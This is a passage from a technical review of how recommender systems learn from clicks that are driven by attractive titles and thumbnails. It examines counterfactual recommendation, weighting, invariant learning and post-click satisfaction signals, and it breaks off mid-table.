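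In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used a larger survey to test the output of a live ranking system. They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter, now X, at least a few times a week. At the time, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and spending at least two minutes on a post.

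Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, while covering the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each participant followed. They then shuffled the two sets together and asked, for each tweet, whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Participants could answer yes, no or indifferent.

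Participants rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the latest tweets, where a standard deviation measures how much ratings varied among the latest tweets. Among political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. Yet Milli and colleagues report that Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one.

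The algorithm changed the tone of the timeline much more than its appeal. Participants judged that the tweets it chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 for political tweets. They also felt angrier after reading them, by 0.27 standard deviations, but slightly happier too, by 0.12.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on what people said they wanted, selecting the ten tweets each person had rated highest out of roughly twenty and breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Asking people what they want can therefore produce a different ranking, but not necessarily a wider range of views.

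The survey has several weaknesses. Its participants were younger than Twitter users overall and more likely to be Democrats. Answering questions about twenty tweets in a row is unlike ordinary scrolling and may have tired people. The question also measured something slightly different from enjoyment, since a person can enjoy angry political posts and still say they would rather not see more of them.

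Tweets also differ from the items in most of the click studies because people can usually read the whole text before most kinds of engagement, such as replying or retweeting. So disappointment after a click can't explain most of the difference Milli and colleagues found. Their result is evidence that people engage with things they later say they don't want, which is a wider problem than the attribute shortcut.

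Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, labelled the basic human values expressed in posts from the X feeds of 715 US users to test whether the ranked feed matched the values those users stated for themselves. They attribute the mismatch to tensions already present in the engagement the algorithm learns from.

### From people to models

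Jung and An found that models can learn which headlines attract clicks. To show that a recommender has an attribute shortcut, researchers also need to find that it ranks attractive but disappointing items above items people would enjoy more.

*Understanding or Manipulation* (2024) compared several recommendation algorithms on synthetic and real-world datasets. It estimated users' preferences before a recommender was trained and interacted with them. A high click-through rate didn't necessarily mean that an algorithm had captured those initial preferences better, because it could also raise the rate by prompting users to choose more documents they had not initially favoured. The training data strongly affected this behaviour, especially in more powerful models. The study measured changes in preference and choice but did not separate titles from content.

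Wang and colleagues trained an existing recommender, MMGCN, on clicks in the ordinary way and compared it with other versions, including one that used their counterfactual recommendation (CR) method. MMGCN combines users' past interactions with features of text, sound and video. Three of their tests help show whether the ordinary version follows attractive titles.

### Scoring a model only on satisfied clicks

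A standard test hides some of a user's clicks and checks whether the model can predict them. A model can score well on that test by favouring attractive titles and thumbnails, so Wang and colleagues hid only clicks on items that satisfied the user.

For each user, they hid up to a tenth of the clicks, chosen at random from the satisfied ones, and trained the model on the rest, satisfied or not. The model then ranked every item the user had not clicked in the training data, and they scored it by how many of the hidden items appeared near the top. If disappointing items with attractive titles take up the top places, fewer hidden items will fit there and the score will fall.

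The ordinary model placed 3.6% of the hidden TikTok videos and 9.8% of the hidden Adressa articles in its top ten. Scores can be this low without a shortcut, because finding a few particular videos among 34,756 is difficult, and the test counts every other video as a mistake, even one the user would have loved but never had the chance to see. The scores are informative only when compared with those of another ranking.

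One such comparison used the like/click ratio. Wang and colleagues took the ordinary model's top twenty items for each user and reordered them by combining each item's original position with its position when ranked by like/click ratio. The share of hidden items in the top ten rose from 3.57% to 3.83% on TikTok and from 9.75% to 10.07% on Adressa. The ordinary model had therefore put some items too high for a ranking meant to predict satisfied clicks. (CR scored higher still, without using any post-click feedback.)

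The improvements are small, partly because reordering can't bring in items from outside the top twenty. The comparison also slightly favours the reordered list, because Wang and colleagues calculated the like/click ratios from the whole dataset, including the satisfied clicks they had hidden for the test. This probably matters little on Adressa, where the average article had 294 clicks, but it could matter more on TikTok.

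More seriously, the user had already clicked every hidden item. Suppose a third video, C, has a dull thumbnail. People click it on 2% of its impressions, but 90% of those who click enjoy it. Per 1,000 impressions, C produces 18 satisfied clicks, while A produces 30 and B produces 64. A test set drawn from these clicks would contain A more often than C, although someone who opens C is six times as likely to enjoy it as someone who opens A. A model could then improve its score by ranking A above C.

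Wang and colleagues acknowledge that attractive items are more likely to enter their test set, whatever their content. They say an unbiased set would require an intervention, which they considered too expensive. For example, a service might show people randomly chosen items and ask them to try each one regardless of its title.

This flaw favours models that rely on titles, so the test may understate how much those models harm users. It may also help explain why a model trained without titles did slightly worse in most of the comparisons, since some of the items it was supposed to find had entered the test set because of their titles.

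### Counting recommendations by like/click ratio

In another test, Wang and colleagues collected the model's top-ranked Adressa articles for every user and counted how often each article appeared. They sorted the articles into five bands by like/click ratio and averaged the counts within each band. A recommender with an attribute shortcut should often recommend articles from the low bands.

Compared with the CR version, the ordinary model recommended more articles with ratios of 0.6 or less and fewer with high ratios, especially those above 0.8. This test doesn't depend on whether a user had already clicked an article, so it avoids part of the problem with the hidden clicks.

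The result shows that the two versions differ, but not how far the ordinary model's ranking is from a good one. Some articles with low average ratios may suit particular readers well. A report on a village council meeting might bore most people who open it and still be the best recommendation for someone who lives in the village. Comparing the ordinary model's recommendations with a random selection of articles, or with those of a model trained on satisfied clicks, would show whether it recommends articles from the low bands unusually often.

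Short but useful articles can also fail the 30-second rule and end up in the low bands with clickbait. A model could therefore appear to improve satisfaction just by recommending longer articles, and the band counts alone can't rule this out.

### Giving an article another article's title

The most direct of the three tests changes the title and keeps the content fixed, much as Upworthy's experiments did, but with a model in place of the visitors. For each hidden item, Wang and colleagues created a fake copy with the same content features but different exposure features (on Adressa, an article's title and short description). They took these from a randomly chosen item with a like/click ratio below 0.5, assuming that such items tend to have attractive but deceptive titles.

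The model then ranked the real and fake items together for each user. The measure was

$$\text{rank gap} = \text{rank}_{\text{fake}} - \text{rank}_{\text{real}}$$

If the real article ranks 10th in the list and its mismatched fake copy ranks 210th, the gap is 200. Wang and colleagues treat a larger gap as better, because a model that resists clickbait should rank the fake copy lower.

CR generally produced larger gaps than the ordinary model, including in most of a random sample of 5,000 cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that CR is better at telling real items from fake ones and reduces the effect of deceptive titles.

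But a random title usually changes the apparent topic as well. Suppose a football fan enjoyed a match report, and the fake copy gives that report a title about a kitchen renovation. The copy should fall in the ranking for this reader even if the new title isn't deceptive, because the item no longer appears to be about football.

Two imaginary models show how serious this problem is. A model that uses only content gives the real and fake articles the same score, because their content is identical. The gap is close to zero, so the model does badly by this measure, even though a misleading title could never affect its scores. A model that uses only titles does well, because it gives the match report a high score and the supposed kitchen article a low one, which makes the gap large. Yet it relies entirely on the features that Wang and colleagues wanted to make less influential.

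A large gap can therefore mean that a model has detected a mismatch between title and content, or that it is highly sensitive to the title's topic. The CR version may have detected a mismatch, but the test can't distinguish the two explanations. The borrowed titles also may not have been attractive. A low like/click ratio on Adressa can mean that an article was short, and a brief traffic notice is unlikely to have a clickbait title.

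As a control, researchers could make a second set of fakes with titles borrowed from items with high like/click ratios. Those titles would disrupt the topic about as much, so if the fakes with low-ratio titles fell further, that would be better evidence that the model was resisting clickbait.

A better test would keep the topic fixed by giving one article two headlines, one of which is known to attract more clicks. If the model ranked the article higher under that headline, it would be responding to the headline's appeal rather than the topic. Upworthy's archive contains thousands of such pairs, but it records only the total clicks for each headline. A personalized recommender would also need the reading histories of the people who clicked.

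## Can the shortcut be removed using click data alone?

Post-click feedback is much scarcer than clicks, so a correction that needed only clicks would suit almost any service. Wang and colleagues designed counterfactual recommendation (CR) to work with clicks alone. They compared it with two simpler fixes, both of which mostly did worse than ordinary training.

### Training without titles

Wang and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by training on content features only, so that the model never saw a title. They did this with MMGCN, the recommender they used throughout, and tested it on the hidden satisfied clicks described above. The content-only model scored below the ordinary one on 10 of 12 comparisons (six measures on each of two datasets), mostly by small margins. On Adressa, the share of hidden articles in the top ten fell from 9.75% to 9.42%, and on TikTok it barely changed. The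 content-only model did slightly better on TikTok by NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for hidden items nearer the top of the list.

As noted earlier, hiding titles removes useful information about what an item is. It also distorts what the model learns about content. If people decide from the exposure features, and their prior beliefs are set aside for simplicity, a model without those features predicts

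$$P(\text{click} \mid u, t) = \sum_{e} P(\text{click} \mid u, e)\; P(e \mid u, t)$$

A click model can attribute clicks to a video's content when the title or thumbnail attracted them. If videos of car crashes tend to have lurid thumbnails, the model learns that crash footage attracts clicks, and it will overestimate the clicks for a crash video with a plain thumbnail. Statisticians call this confounding. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) argues that services often cause it by leaving available features out of their click models.

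### Weighting the clicks

The other simple fix, inverse propensity weighting, gives more weight to records that were unlikely to enter the log. If a service showed one video to 90% of its users and another to 10%, each record of the second would count nine times as much as a record of the first. The weighted log then resembles one from a service that chose items at random.

Wang and colleagues adapted an earlier version of this method to MMGCN, and it scored below ordinary training on all 12 measures. On Adressa, the share of hidden articles in the top ten dropped to 8.04%. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of estimating the propensities, the probabilities that determine the weights.

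Knowing the exact propensities wouldn't remove the shortcut either. In the earlier example, people clicked video A on 20% of its impressions and video B on 8%. Correct weights would compensate for B's fewer impressions, but they would recover the same two rates and leave A in first place. If the service instead weighted each click by the inverse of the video's own click-through rate, then per 1,000 impressions A's 200 clicks would count five times each and B's 80 clicks 12.5 times each, giving both videos a weighted total of 1,000. That would remove A's advantage, but also every other difference reflected in the click rates, including real differences in interest.

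### How counterfactual recommendation works

CR starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In this graph, the exposure and content features point to a combined representation of the item, which points to the score. The exposure features also point straight to the score, the direct path described earlier. A title can therefore affect the score directly, because people click attractive titles, or through the item representation, because the title helps describe the item.

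They use an example about education and income to explain how to separate the two effects. A degree may raise Joe's income directly, and it may also raise it by making him more skilled. The total effect is his income with the degree and the skills it gave him, minus his income with neither. The natural direct effect is what the degree would add if Joe had only the skills of someone without qualifications. Nobody can observe Joe with the degree but without the skills it gave him, so his income in that case has to be estimated, which is why the method is called counterfactual.

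For a recommender, the total effect is the score of an item with all its features minus the score of an item with none. The natural direct effect of the exposure features is the score of an imaginary item that has a title and picture but nothing else, again minus the score of an item with no features. CR subtracts the direct effect from the total effect. The score of the featureless item cancels, which leaves

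$$Y_{CR} = Y_{u,i,e} - Y_{u,i^*,e}$$

The first term is the real item's score, and the second is the imaginary item's score. The asterisk means the item representation receives no features.

CR computes these scores with two predictors. One gives a score *Y*<sub>ui</sub> based on all the item's features, including its title. The other gives a score *Y*<sub>ue</sub> based on the exposure features alone. CR combines them by multiplication:

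$$Y_{u,i,e} = Y_{ui} \times \sigma(Y_{ue})$$

The sigmoid function σ turns the second score into a multiplier close to 1 for a title the user is likely to click and close to 0 for one the user is likely to ignore.

Both predictors learn from the same click log, by minimizing a loss with two parts:

$$\sum_{(u,\,i,\,y)\,\in\,D} \Big[\, l\big(Y_{u,i,e},\, y\big) + \alpha\, l\big(Y_{ue},\, y\big) \Big]$$

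The first part of the loss trains the combined score to predict clicks. The second part trains the exposure-only predictor to predict the same clicks alone, because its score has to stand in for that of the imaginary item with only a title. α sets the weight of the second part, and values of 1 or 2 worked best. In these experiments, the loss penalized the model unless each clicked item scored higher than the random item paired with it, so the scores are not probabilities and can be greater than 1.

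The subtraction happens only when the service ranks items. The imaginary item needs some value in place of *Y*<sub>ui</sub>, and without features nothing distinguishes one item from another. Wang and colleagues therefore use the same number for all of them: *c*<sub>u</sub>, the average of the user's *Y*<sub>ui</sub> scores over every item. The final score is

$$Y_{CR} = Y_{ui}\,\sigma(Y_{ue}) - c_u\,\sigma(Y_{ue}) = (Y_{ui} - c_u)\,\sigma(Y_{ue})$$

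In an invented example, the user's average score is 1. Item A has an attractive title, and item B has a plainer title but a higher item score.

| Item | Item score | Title multiplier | Score before subtraction | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Before the subtraction, A ranks first. CR then subtracts 0.9 from A and 0.6 from B, which puts B ahead. The amounts differ because CR first multiplies *c*<sub>u</sub> by each item's title multiplier, so the items with the most attractive titles lose the most. Subtracting the same number from every item's final score would have left the order unchanged.

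Computing the average takes 34,756 scores for each user in the TikTok data. A large service that fully scores only a few hundred candidates would have to estimate *c*<sub>u</sub> from a sample of items.

### Why an attractive title still helps

The final formula still includes the title multiplier. If B's producer found a more attractive title that raised its multiplier from 0.6 to 0.9, B's final score would rise from 0.30 to 0.45. For an item that scores below the user's average, a more attractive title lowers the final score. An item with a score of 0.8 would get −0.12 with a multiplier of 0.6 and −0.18 with a multiplier of 0.9.

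Few people would see that reversal, because a service that picks ten videos out of tens of thousands is choosing among items that score far above the user's average. For those items, a more attractive title always raises the final score. For example, an item with a score of 1.4 and a multiplier of 0.9 would get 0.36 and rank above B, even though B has the higher item score. CR therefore lowers the ranking of mediocre items with attractive titles but still favours attractive titles among items near the top of the ranking.

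Adding the two predictors' scores instead of multiplying them would remove the multiplier from the ranking. If *g* is some function of the exposure-only score, then

$$\big(Y_{ui} + g(Y_{ue})\big) - \big(c_u + g(Y_{ue})\big) = Y_{ui} - c_u$$

The service would then rank items by *Y*<sub>ui</sub> alone. The exposure-only predictor would be used only during training, when it could account for some of the clicks and so change what the other predictor learned. Wang and colleagues used Adressa to compare several ways of combining the scores.

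| Combination | What decides the user's ranking | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | One predictor with all features | 0.0817 |
| Multiply by sigmoid (standard CR) | Item score above average × title multiplier | 0.0878 |
| Multiply by tanh | Item score above average × title multiplier | 0.0861 |
| Add sigmoid | Item score only | 0.0877 |
| Add tanh | Item score only | 0.0889 |
| Add the raw score | Item score only | 0.0598 |

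NDCG@10 is NDCG for the top ten places. Tanh is a function like the sigmoid, but it ranges from −1 to 1. Adding the tanh of the exposure-only score did best, ahead of the standard version of CR. Adding the raw score did far worse than ordinary training.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the limited flexibility of a plain sum, and note that the bounds of the function seem to matter. The bounds probably matter because, without them, the exposure-only predictor can account for most of the clicks, including those people made because the title named a subject they liked. When the service discards that predictor, it also loses this information about their interests. The sigmoid and tanh functions limit this loss.

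Even with addition, the title has some influence, because *Y*<sub>ui</sub> uses all the item's features. Wang and colleagues keep this influence so that the title can help describe the item.

### How much CR improved recommendations

CR raised NDCG@10 by 11.1% over ordinary training on TikTok, from 0.0333 to 0.0370, and by 7.5% on Adressa. The absolute gains were modest. On TikTok, the top ten contained an average of 0.256 hidden items per user with ordinary training and 0.269 with CR, or about one more for every 77 users. On Adressa, the top ten contained about one more for every 32 users with CR.

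Less than half of this improvement came from the counterfactual subtraction. Wang and colleagues also tested a variant with the same training but no subtraction and reported its results for the top twenty places.

| NDCG@20 | TikTok | Adressa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0430 | 0.1059 |
| CR without subtraction | 0.0461 | 0.1122 |
| CR | 0.0476 | 0.1133 |

The variant without subtraction achieved about two-thirds of CR's gain on TikTok and 85% on Adressa. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their causal graph. But the variant still ranks items by a score trained to predict clicks, and its extra predictor and extra loss term could each make an ordinary click model more accurate. A control with an equally large second predictor, but no special role for exposure features, would have helped to separate these explanations.

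The way Wang and colleagues estimated the direct effect also made a small difference. On the path through the item representation, the imaginary item can either keep its real content features or have none. Removing them worked better on both datasets, raising the share of hidden items in the top twenty from 6.71% to 6.83% on TikTok and from 16.67% to 17.12% on Adressa. The researchers had expected this because content can reveal exposure features.

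In another experiment, the researchers discarded the Adressa articles with the highest like/click ratios, so that a smaller share of the remaining clicks led to likes. CR's lead over ordinary training stayed about the same until they had discarded 40% of the articles, then grew sharply. This fits the idea that CR helps most when many clicks don't lead to likes, although discarding articles also left fewer to recommend and less training data.

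The TikTok test covered only part of what viewers see before they click, because the caption was its only exposure feature. If the model could partly infer the cover image from the footage, the cover's appeal could enter the item score, and CR would not subtract it as a direct effect. All the tests used stored logs, so they don't show how real users would respond to CR's recommendations. The hidden clicks also favour items with attractive titles, and the title-swap test can't separate resistance to clickbait from sensitivity to the topic.

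Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Hidden Confounding Effects for Causal Recommendation*, reran CR using its published code. They trained on the earliest 70% of the clicks and tested on later likes, which is closer to how a service works than hiding clicks at random. They also added data from Kwai, a short-video service, where the exposure features did come from cover images. CR placed 2.09% of the test videos in the top fifty on TikTok and 1.64% on Kwai, compared with 1.81% and 1.58% for a model trained only on likes. But they didn't include an ordinary model trained on all clicks, so their results don't confirm CR's main advantage. Two of them had also worked on CR, so the test wasn't fully independent.

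### What can clicks teach about content?

A more basic objection to any method that uses only clicks is that people can't see the content when they decide to click, so their clicks can't show whether they would enjoy it. Wang and colleagues expect CR to lower the rank of items with "dissatisfying" content, but the training data contains no information about which content dissatisfies people.

In the original example, 15% of the people who clicked video A enjoyed it, compared with 80% for video B. Suppose people's tastes were different and these figures were swapped, but people still clicked each video at the same rate. The log, titles, thumbnails and footage would all be identical, so any method that used only these would rank the videos the same way in both cases, and in one case it would favour the video that fewer people enjoyed.

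The same difficulty affects how CR divides a score between its two predictors. In the worked example, A's combined score of 0.99 came from an item score of 1.1 and a multiplier of 0.9. An item score of 1.5 and a multiplier of 0.66 would give the same combined score, so they would fit the first part of the loss equally well. But if the user's average stayed at 1, A's final score would be 0.33 instead of 0.09, and A would rank above B. Only the second part of the loss, which trains the exposure-only predictor, can separate the two divisions, and it also uses only clicks.

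The best reply is that content features show what an item is about. Most titles are roughly accurate, so someone who likes gardening clicks many videos that do contain gardening, and a model can learn to associate that person with gardening footage. If a video has a gardening title but mostly advertises a casino, its content matches the person's history poorly, and its item score may be lower than its title would suggest. CR's subtraction would then give this mismatch more influence on the ranking.

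Content can also help a model identify an item's producer. When people know the producer, their clicks partly reflect how much they enjoyed its past items, and the item score can then pick up that information.

These replies apply to only some clickbait. A model might learn to demote the video about an invented resignation if its footage has nothing to do with politics, but a dull gardening video with an exciting gardening title would give it no such mismatch to learn from. CR assumes that the part of a score that the title alone can't explain is a better guide to enjoyment than the whole score. That may often be true, but a service would need post-click feedback to check it.

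Evidence is mixed on whether recommenders learn much from item features like these. *Do Recommender Systems Really Leverage Multimodal Content?* (2025) replaced products' visual features with random noise and found that recommenders generally did better with the real features, though the difference was fairly small for one model. *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?* (2025) found that most models did about as well without images, and that two older models, VBPR and BM3, still performed well when meaningless vectors replaced all the item features. Text mattered more than images for most models. Neither result shows that a model has learned which content people enjoy, since a feature can improve predictions just by indicating the topic.

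### The same correction for product images

*CausalRec* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar subtraction to pictures in online shops. In its example, a shopper who wants a white cotton T-shirt clicks several white T-shirts that look right but turn out to be polyester. The shopper clicks because of the photographs but decides whether to buy based on the material.

A product's photograph is harder to correct for than a headline because appearance is also part of what the shopper is buying. Qiu and colleagues first tried the correction on VBPR, which adds a score for the picture to a score for the match between shopper and product. As with CR's additive versions, the subtraction cancels the picture's score and leaves only the match score. This would discard useful information about clothes, where looks matter a lot.

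Their own model, CausalRec, therefore uses the picture twice. It multiplies three scores: how well the product matches the shopper, how well the product and its picture together suit the shopper's taste, and how much the picture catches the shopper's eye. To rank products, it subtracts from the result a version that keeps the eye-catching score but calculates the other two for a featureless product. A setting λ controls how much the model subtracts, from nothing at 0 to the full amount at 1.

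The same setting could be added to CR, which would then rank items by (*Y*<sub>ui</sub> − λ*c*<sub>u</sub>) σ(*Y*<sub>ue</sub>). In the worked example, B overtakes A once λ exceeds 0.3. Qiu and colleagues found that CausalRec's results on four kinds of Amazon products improved as λ rose towards 1, but got much worse at larger values.

Across eight Amazon datasets, CausalRec's NDCG for the top fifty places was 15% to 54% higher than that of the best competing model. But the test measured how well it predicted recorded interactions of the same kind it was trained on. If pictures misled shoppers in the training data, they also misled them in the test data, and a model that fully corrected for this should have lost some accuracy. CausalRec may have gained accuracy by using pictures better to predict interactions. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that testing on biased data is "relatively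 unfair", and suggest using explicit ratings or live experiments in future.

### Features that predict clicks everywhere

Invariant learning looks for features whose relationship with people's behaviour stays the same under different conditions. Lin and colleagues, whose job-recommendation example appeared earlier, group similar interactions into "environments" using a standard clustering method. They then learn a mask, which gives each feature a number from 0 to 1 that controls how much of it reaches the model. A penalty discourages masks that work much better in some environments than in others, so features that are useful in only a few environments should get low numbers. In a further training step, the model learns to give an item a similar representation with and without the suspect features, so that those features don't influence the remaining ones.

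Lin and colleagues tested this on food orders from Meituan and job recommendations from the site XING. For XING, they also built a test set in which work experience related to people's responses differently than in the training data. They didn't test titles or thumbnails.

Invariant learning seems poorly suited to removing the attribute shortcut. It looks for stable predictors of clicks, and would keep attractive titles because they probably bring in clicks under most conditions. *Pareto Invariant Representation Learning for Multimedia Recommendation* (Huang, Li and Li, 2023) separates features that vary from those that don't, and describes the stable ones as "intrinsic factors that attract user attention". A striking thumbnail could fit that description. Invariant learning could still help with a style of title that works only on one section of a site or for one group of readers.

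*User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation* (2025) extended invariant learning to data with several kinds of user behaviour. Such data can provide labels other than clicks, which would avoid part of the problem.

### Comparing a title with its article

A model can also check, without feedback from readers, whether a title agrees with the text. *Don't Click the Bait* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a headline saying that McDonald's will stop serving the Big Mac. According to the article's abstract, the change affected only one new restaurant in Paris.

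Their method trains a news recommender on clicks, with an added loss that compares titles and abstracts. A language model first turns each abstract into a short title, so the two texts are similar in length. The added loss then pulls the representation of the original title towards that of its own abstract and away from those of other articles. This is meant to make the model represent the Big Mac headline as news about one restaurant in Paris, and so ignore its misleading part.

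On data from Microsoft News, the method scored a clicked article above an unclicked one 68.9% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the best alternative. This small improvement in predicting clicks doesn't show that readers would be more satisfied, and a recommender that resisted misleading headlines might well predict clicks less accurately. The method also has no separate penalty for titles that don't match their articles. If the abstract makes a poor article sound interesting, comparing the title with the abstract won't reveal the problem.

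### Keeping part of what is subtracted

*Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports Meta's live tests of a related kind of subtraction on Instagram. It splits each prediction of a like, comment or other engagement into a baseline and an increment. The baseline is, for example, the viewer's usual rate of liking posts or the post's general popularity. The increment is how far this viewer's predicted response to this post exceeds that baseline. The predicted chance of a like depended heavily on the viewer's habits, and its rank correlation with the viewer's past like rate was 0.69.

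Many earlier corrections remove the baseline. Chen and colleagues argue that this is the wrong default, partly because a post that many people love deserves to reach more people. They instead keep the original prediction and add the increment as a second term with its own weight. For each of six such terms, they compared four versions of the feed, using neither the prediction nor the increment, the prediction alone, the increment alone, or both. Using both gave better estimated results than either single-term version in 11 of 13 comparisons across terms and metrics. Of 26 contrasts with the single-term versions, 17 significantly favoured using both and one significantly favoured the single-term version.

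If CR kept both its original score and its corrected score, with weights *w* and *v*, the result would be

$$w\,Y_{ui}\,\sigma(Y_{ue}) + v\,(Y_{ui} - c_u)\,\sigma(Y_{ue}) = (w + v)\left(Y_{ui} - \frac{v}{w + v}\,c_u\right)\sigma(Y_{ue})$$

This is the same as subtracting only part of the direct effect, with λ equal to *v*/(*w* + *v*). The Instagram results suggest that a service should test partial subtraction before adopting full subtraction. They are only indirect evidence about CR, though, because Chen and colleagues corrected for viewers' habits, popularity and the mix of available posts, not for the appeal of titles or cover images. Meta could also set its weights using live engagement, whereas a service with only click data would have no measure of satisfaction for choosing how much to subtract.

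## Do signals from after the click solve the problem?

A service that records what people do after clicking can aim directly at satisfied clicks. The probability that showing an item leads to one is

$$P(\text{satisfied click}) = P(\text{click}) \times P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{click})$$

For the two invented videos, the products are the 0.03 for A and 0.064 for B given earlier, so B ranks first.

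The formula still rewards attractive thumbnails, because they raise the first factor. Video C, the one with the dull thumbnail, pleases 90% of the people who open it but scores only 0.018, less than A. The formula also ignores A's 170 disappointed clicks per 1,000 impressions. If the service charges a penalty λ for each disappointed click, the score becomes

$$P(\text{click}) \times \big[P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{click}) - \lambda\,\big(1 - P(\text{satisfied} \mid \text{click})\big)\big]$$

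A then scores 0.03 − 0.17λ and C scores 0.018 − 0.002λ, so C overtakes A once λ exceeds about 0.07. Even a service willing to accept up to ten disappointed clicks for one satisfied click (λ = 0.1) would rank C above A.

### Predicting clicks and satisfaction together

The service needs both probabilities before it shows an item. Engineers often estimate them with a multitask model, a single network with several outputs. Its lower layers turn the features of the user and the item into a shared representation. One output uses this representation to predict a click, and another uses it to predict satisfaction after a click. Training minimizes

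$$\sum_{\text{impressions}} l(\hat{p},\, y) \;+\; w \sum_{\text{clicks}} l(\hat{q},\, z)$$

Here *p̂* is the predicted chance of a click, *y* is the click label, *q̂* is the predicted chance of satisfaction, *z* is the satisfaction label, and *w* is the weight of the satisfaction task.

Sharing the lower layers lets the satisfaction output benefit from the much larger number of clicks, but it may leave that output with a representation that mostly describes titles and thumbnails. A compromise is to learn how much each task should share. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system for a large video site that uses a design called Multi-gate Mixture-of-Experts. All the tasks share several small networks, called experts, and the model learns a separate mix of them for each task.

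The model learns to predict satisfaction only from people who clicked, and most of them expected to like the item. Suppose a service shows a chess video to 1,000 chess players and 1,000 other people. Among the players, 100 click and 90 of those enjoy it. Among the others, 5 click and 1 enjoys it. If the model doesn't distinguish the two groups, it predicts that anyone who clicks has an 87% chance (91 in 105) of being satisfied. Among the non-players who click, only 20% are satisfied. A flexible model with plenty of data could learn both rates, but five clicks are very little to learn from.

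Engineers can reduce this problem by training the product of the two outputs on every impression, with a label of 1 for a satisfied click and 0 for everything else. Training then uses all 1,000 impressions to other people, which show that a satisfied click is rare in that group. Engineers still can't tell whether the 995 who didn't click would have enjoyed the video.

Film ratings have the same weakness, because people rate only films they have seen. Yixin Wang and colleagues (2020) try to correct for this by modelling which films each person is likely to watch and using the result when they model the ratings.

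### Reading time, completion, skips and likes

The formula doesn't specify how to decide whether someone was satisfied. Reading and viewing time are the easiest signals to collect, but they measure attention rather than enjoyment. *Quality Effects on User Preferences and Behaviors in Mobile News Streaming* reports that people read low-quality news differently from high-quality news, and that a service that ignores quality may therefore misinterpret their behaviour.

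Viewing time also depends on how long the item is. If people watch a 15-second clip for 12 seconds on average and a 20-minute lecture for 6 minutes, the lecture gets 30 times as much viewing time, but people watch 80% of the clip and only 30% of the lecture. Neither measure shows which video they enjoyed more.

Completion is also a biased signal of enjoyment. Yi (2022) points out in *Addressing Confounding Feature Issue for Causal Recommendation* that short videos are easier to finish, even when the viewer doesn't like them.

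Viewers may skip a video because they dislike it, have already seen it or have no time. *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System* (2023), which describes a system at the Chinese video service Kuaishou, notes that skipping doesn't directly reveal preference. Skips can still be useful because they are so common. In tests reported in *FeedRec* (2021), a news recommender that used several kinds of feedback performed worse when any one kind was removed. Clicks mattered most, followed by skips. Finishing an article or quickly closing it also helped, while shares and dislikes contributed relatively little, perhaps because they were rare.

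Likes, shares and dislikes express an opinion more directly, though people use them differently. YouTube gives the example of someone who shares every video they watch, including those they would rate one or two stars, and says its system gives less weight to that person's shares. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% didn't know about the site's "Not interested" button, so a service can't assume that people who never press it are content.

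### Surveys and the people who answer them

Platforms can ask people directly whether they were satisfied, but few respond. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) studied a large recommender at Google that used surveys to collect ratings of items people had recently watched or read. People answered only about 2% of the surveys, and satisfied people were more likely to answer.

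Surveys can overstate satisfaction when people who enjoyed a video are more likely to respond. Suppose a service surveys 1,000 people who enjoyed a video and 1,000 who didn't. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the second respond, it receives 30 favourable answers and 10 unfavourable ones. 75% of the answers are then favourable, although only 50% of the people surveyed enjoyed the video.

Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a multitask model to predict both a person's survey rating and their chance of responding. They weighted each answer by the inverse of its predicted response rate. In the example, weights of about 33 for each favourable answer and 100 for each unfavourable one would correct for the difference in response rates.

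The model predicts responses from features of the user, the item and the context, such as the device and time of day, so it can find those weights only if satisfied and dissatisfied viewers differ on these features. If they don't, it predicts a 2% response rate for everyone, and the estimate stays at 75%. The method can correct for a topic or type of user that produces few answers, but not for dissatisfied people who answer less often than otherwise similar satisfied people.

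In a live test, Christakopoulou and colleagues found that the corrected model reduced dissatisfying experiences overall, with larger improvements among people who rarely answered surveys. They also limited how large or small the weights could be, so that a few answers wouldn't dominate training. This made the estimates more stable but left some bias in them.

Researchers have also tried to infer the missing survey answers from people's behaviour. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), most existing methods still depend on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or offline data.

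### When better labels give worse recommendations

The simplest way to use post-click feedback is to discard every click that didn't satisfy the user and train on the rest. Wen, Yang and Estrin (2019), in *Leveraging Post-click Feedback for Content Recommendations*, developed a method that keeps more of the data. Items the user clicked and completed count as positive examples. Items the user clicked and then skipped, and items the user never clicked, both count as negative examples, but with different weights, so the model can learn more from a skip than from an item the person may never have noticed. Their code applies the method to data from Spotify and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

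Wang and colleagues adapted both approaches to MMGCN and compared them with ordinary training on all clicks. They also tested the reordering described earlier, which combines the ordinary model's ranking with each item's like/click ratio.

| Method | NDCG@10 on TikTok | Change | NDCG@10 on Adressa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0333 | | 0.0817 | |
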